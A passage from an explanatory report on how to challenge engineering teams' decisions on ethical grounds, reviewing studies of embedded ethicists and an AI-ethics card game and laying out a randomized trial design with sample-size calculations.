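The measure of awareness is also weak, because Flipse and colleagues compare answers to similar questions from the first and last interviews, and the later wording was often easier to answer. In the first interview, Flipse asked the fermentation researcher whether the work had any societal goals, and the researcher hesitated before suggesting sustainability. In the last, Flipse asked what the goals were, and the researcher confidently gave the same answer. The geneticist first had to say whether he had been "confronted"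 with ethical issues in the past year, and later only whether he could think of any ethical aspects of his work. A person could answer no to the first question and yes to the second without having become more aware of ethical issues.

The participants came to accept the meetings. Beforehand, four of the five considered them extra to their job, while afterwards all five considered them part of it. One thought a complete outsider could not have contributed in the same way. The participants were speaking to the person who had run the meetings, which may have made them kinder, and the study had no comparison group.

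In *Improving industrial R&D practices with social and ethical aspects*, Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2014) used a comparative study to ask whether attention to social and ethical aspects could measurably improve research projects in food technology. They did not ask whether one way of presenting a challenge works better than another. In the STIR studies at Delft, Arizona State and DSM, nobody deliberately presented challenges as questions to one group and as verdicts to another.

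### Permission to criticise in a card game

Challenges can also come from inside a team, though members may not voice them. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what gives people a "license to critique", the sense that they are allowed to raise a concern even if the official guidelines don't mention it. They recruited 16 people in four existing teams that had all discussed AI ethics before. Three teams worked at two technology companies, and the fourth was a group of activists.

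Each team spent 90 minutes playing *What Could Go Wrong?*, a card game about the harms of technology. One card names an automated product, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards for users or events, such as a blind user, random crashes or locusts, and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed 15 of the 16 players individually and asked how the game compared with discussions at work.

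People held back at work for reasons that had little to do with how anyone phrased a challenge. One woman was trying to disagree less after hearing that she was too negative. Another found it hard to speak up at large company meetings, where the chat filled with praise for the new technology being presented. Engineers sometimes dismissed a concern as an "edge case". Topics such as the climate impact of language models seemed out of scope because the team couldn't act on them or the company had already decided to use the models.

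Several things made criticism easier during the game. The products were hypothetical, so nobody was attacking a colleague's project. Most of the company players had no manager in the room, and one remarked that nothing they talked about would affect next month's pay. Players also felt safer with colleagues whose views they knew. One man's team often discussed safety, but it was during the game that he first told them he had worked on a robot that killed its operator.

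Members of the team that did play with its manager said they spoke freely, and one explained that they were all peers with experience of formal ethics work. A manager's presence doesn't always silence people, though employees may be reluctant to tell a researcher when it does.

This freedom seemed unlikely to last beyond the game. A member of the same team had seen hypothetical exercises work well in earlier ethics training, but said people became defensive once the conversation turned to their own projects. They worried about how the projects would look and stopped exploring what could go wrong. Another player called the session a "non-work space", which suggests she didn't expect it to change a product.

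Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly. This is an informed prediction, since they relied on interviews and didn't observe the teams' later project meetings. Their reasoning is persuasive, though, because people felt free to criticise precisely when their criticism had no consequences. A hypothetical case reduces defensiveness much as the softened wording does. The repair team could comfortably discuss bias in a food delivery robot because nobody would have to postpone a pilot as a result.

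The game may have a more modest use, because players learned which colleagues shared their concerns. One said it showed her who her allies were. If the designer and a junior engineer on the repair team discover they both worry about halting English, they can raise it together at the next planning meeting. Widder and colleagues think such alliances could eventually support collective action, but they didn't follow any in their study.

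How engineers receive a challenge framed as shared inquiry depends heavily on who is present and what is at stake. If a facilitator rewords a challenge this way but also sends the manager out and switches to a hypothetical product, nobody can tell which change made the engineers more open.

### A trial of framing alone

Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed ran controlled experiments. The experiment with sticky stories did compare groups, but it varied the content of the stories and not how anyone framed a challenge. A trial of collaborative framing would have to do the opposite and keep the content fixed. It could work like this:

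1. Before a workshop, the facilitators choose one real decision that the team has made and collect the evidence against it. They write the challenge as a verdict and as a shared inquiry, with the same evidence and the same demand.
2. Engineers from other teams read one version each. They rate how serious the problem sounds and write down what the facilitator wants the team to do. If the two versions get different answers, the facilitators rewrite them.
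3. Each participant privately rates the decision from 0 (go ahead unchanged) to 100 (stop until the problem is fixed).
4. A computer randomly assigns the whole team to one wording. Every team hears the same explanation of the facilitators' role and powers, so that reassurance about blocked launches can't account for a difference.
5. The facilitators deliver the challenge and lead the discussion. Over the course of the trial, each of them uses both wordings equally often.
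6. Participants rate the decision again in private, along with how far they felt under attack. Three months later, assessors who don't know which wording a team heard check what it has changed.

In a trial comparing challenges worded as shared inquiry with challenges worded as verdicts, the facilitators would know which wording they were using. This is a serious problem if they believe in shared inquiry, because they might deliver the verdict rudely or without conviction. Independent listeners could use recordings to check the facilitators' tone and whether they stated the evidence and the demand in full. Facilitators should deliver the verdict as a competent, direct colleague would, because comparing politeness with rudeness would show only that they shouldn't be rude.

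### How many teams it needs

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect that the trial should be able to detect. Researchers often plan for a medium effect, which is half a standard deviation. If people's ratings of the decision have a standard deviation of 20 points, a medium effect is a 10-point difference between the two groups' average ratings.

A standard formula gives the number of people in each group, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations:

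*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With *d* = 0.5, the formula gives 62.7 people in each group, and a small correction for estimating the standard deviation from the data raises this to about 64.

That would be enough if everyone responded independently, but members of a team influence one another. At Google, for example, one participant accepted the facilitators' approach and others followed. Twelve people from one team therefore provide less information than 12 people from 12 teams, so researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of a team and *r* is the correlation between its members' answers. With teams of 12 and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each group then needs about 135 people,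 which takes 12 teams.

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Correlation within teams | Multiplier | People per group | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 100 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 135 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 205 | 18 |

With 12 teams per group, the trial needs 24 teams and 288 people. Google's programme ran about 12 workshops a year, so a programme of that size could finish the trial in two years. Recruiting a few extra teams would be wise, because some will drop out or reorganise. If framing has a smaller effect of 0.3 standard deviations, each group needs about 31 teams, and the same programme would take more than five years.

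### Why changed decisions have to count

The trial could easily produce a misleading success if it measured only how participants felt. They might enjoy the shared inquiry more because they heard it as optional. The private ratings and the later check on the product help to distinguish the possible results:

| Feeling of attack under shared inquiry | Decisions revised under shared inquiry | Likely meaning |
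|---|---|---|
| Lower | More | The claim is right |
| Lower | About the same | The session is pleasanter but no more effective |
| Lower | Fewer | The framing weakened the challenge |
| About the same | More | The framing helps in some other way, perhaps by drawing on what the engineers know |

Twenty-four teams are enough to detect a medium difference in the private ratings, but not in what teams do. A team either postpones its pilot or doesn't, so each team provides only one result. With 12 teams per group, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as three teams revising their decision after a verdict and nine after a shared inquiry. To detect a rise from 25% to 50% of teams, the trial would need about 55 teams in each group, or roughly nine years of workshops at Google's pace.

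A feasible trial would therefore use the private ratings for its main comparison and report the teams' later decisions as weaker, supporting evidence. Several companies could run the same trial and combine their results, which would show whether the result holds in more than one engineering culture.

More revisions aren't always better, because the facilitator may be wrong. Suppose the repair team investigates the 14 pairs and finds that the halting versions left out how much water was leaking. When someone adds that detail, the model ranks both versions equally. The team would be right to reject the claim that the model penalises halting English, though it might now change the request form to ask tenants how much water is leaking. The assessors should judge whether a team's reasons account for the evidence, and give full credit to a team that examined the challenge properly and kept its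 decision.
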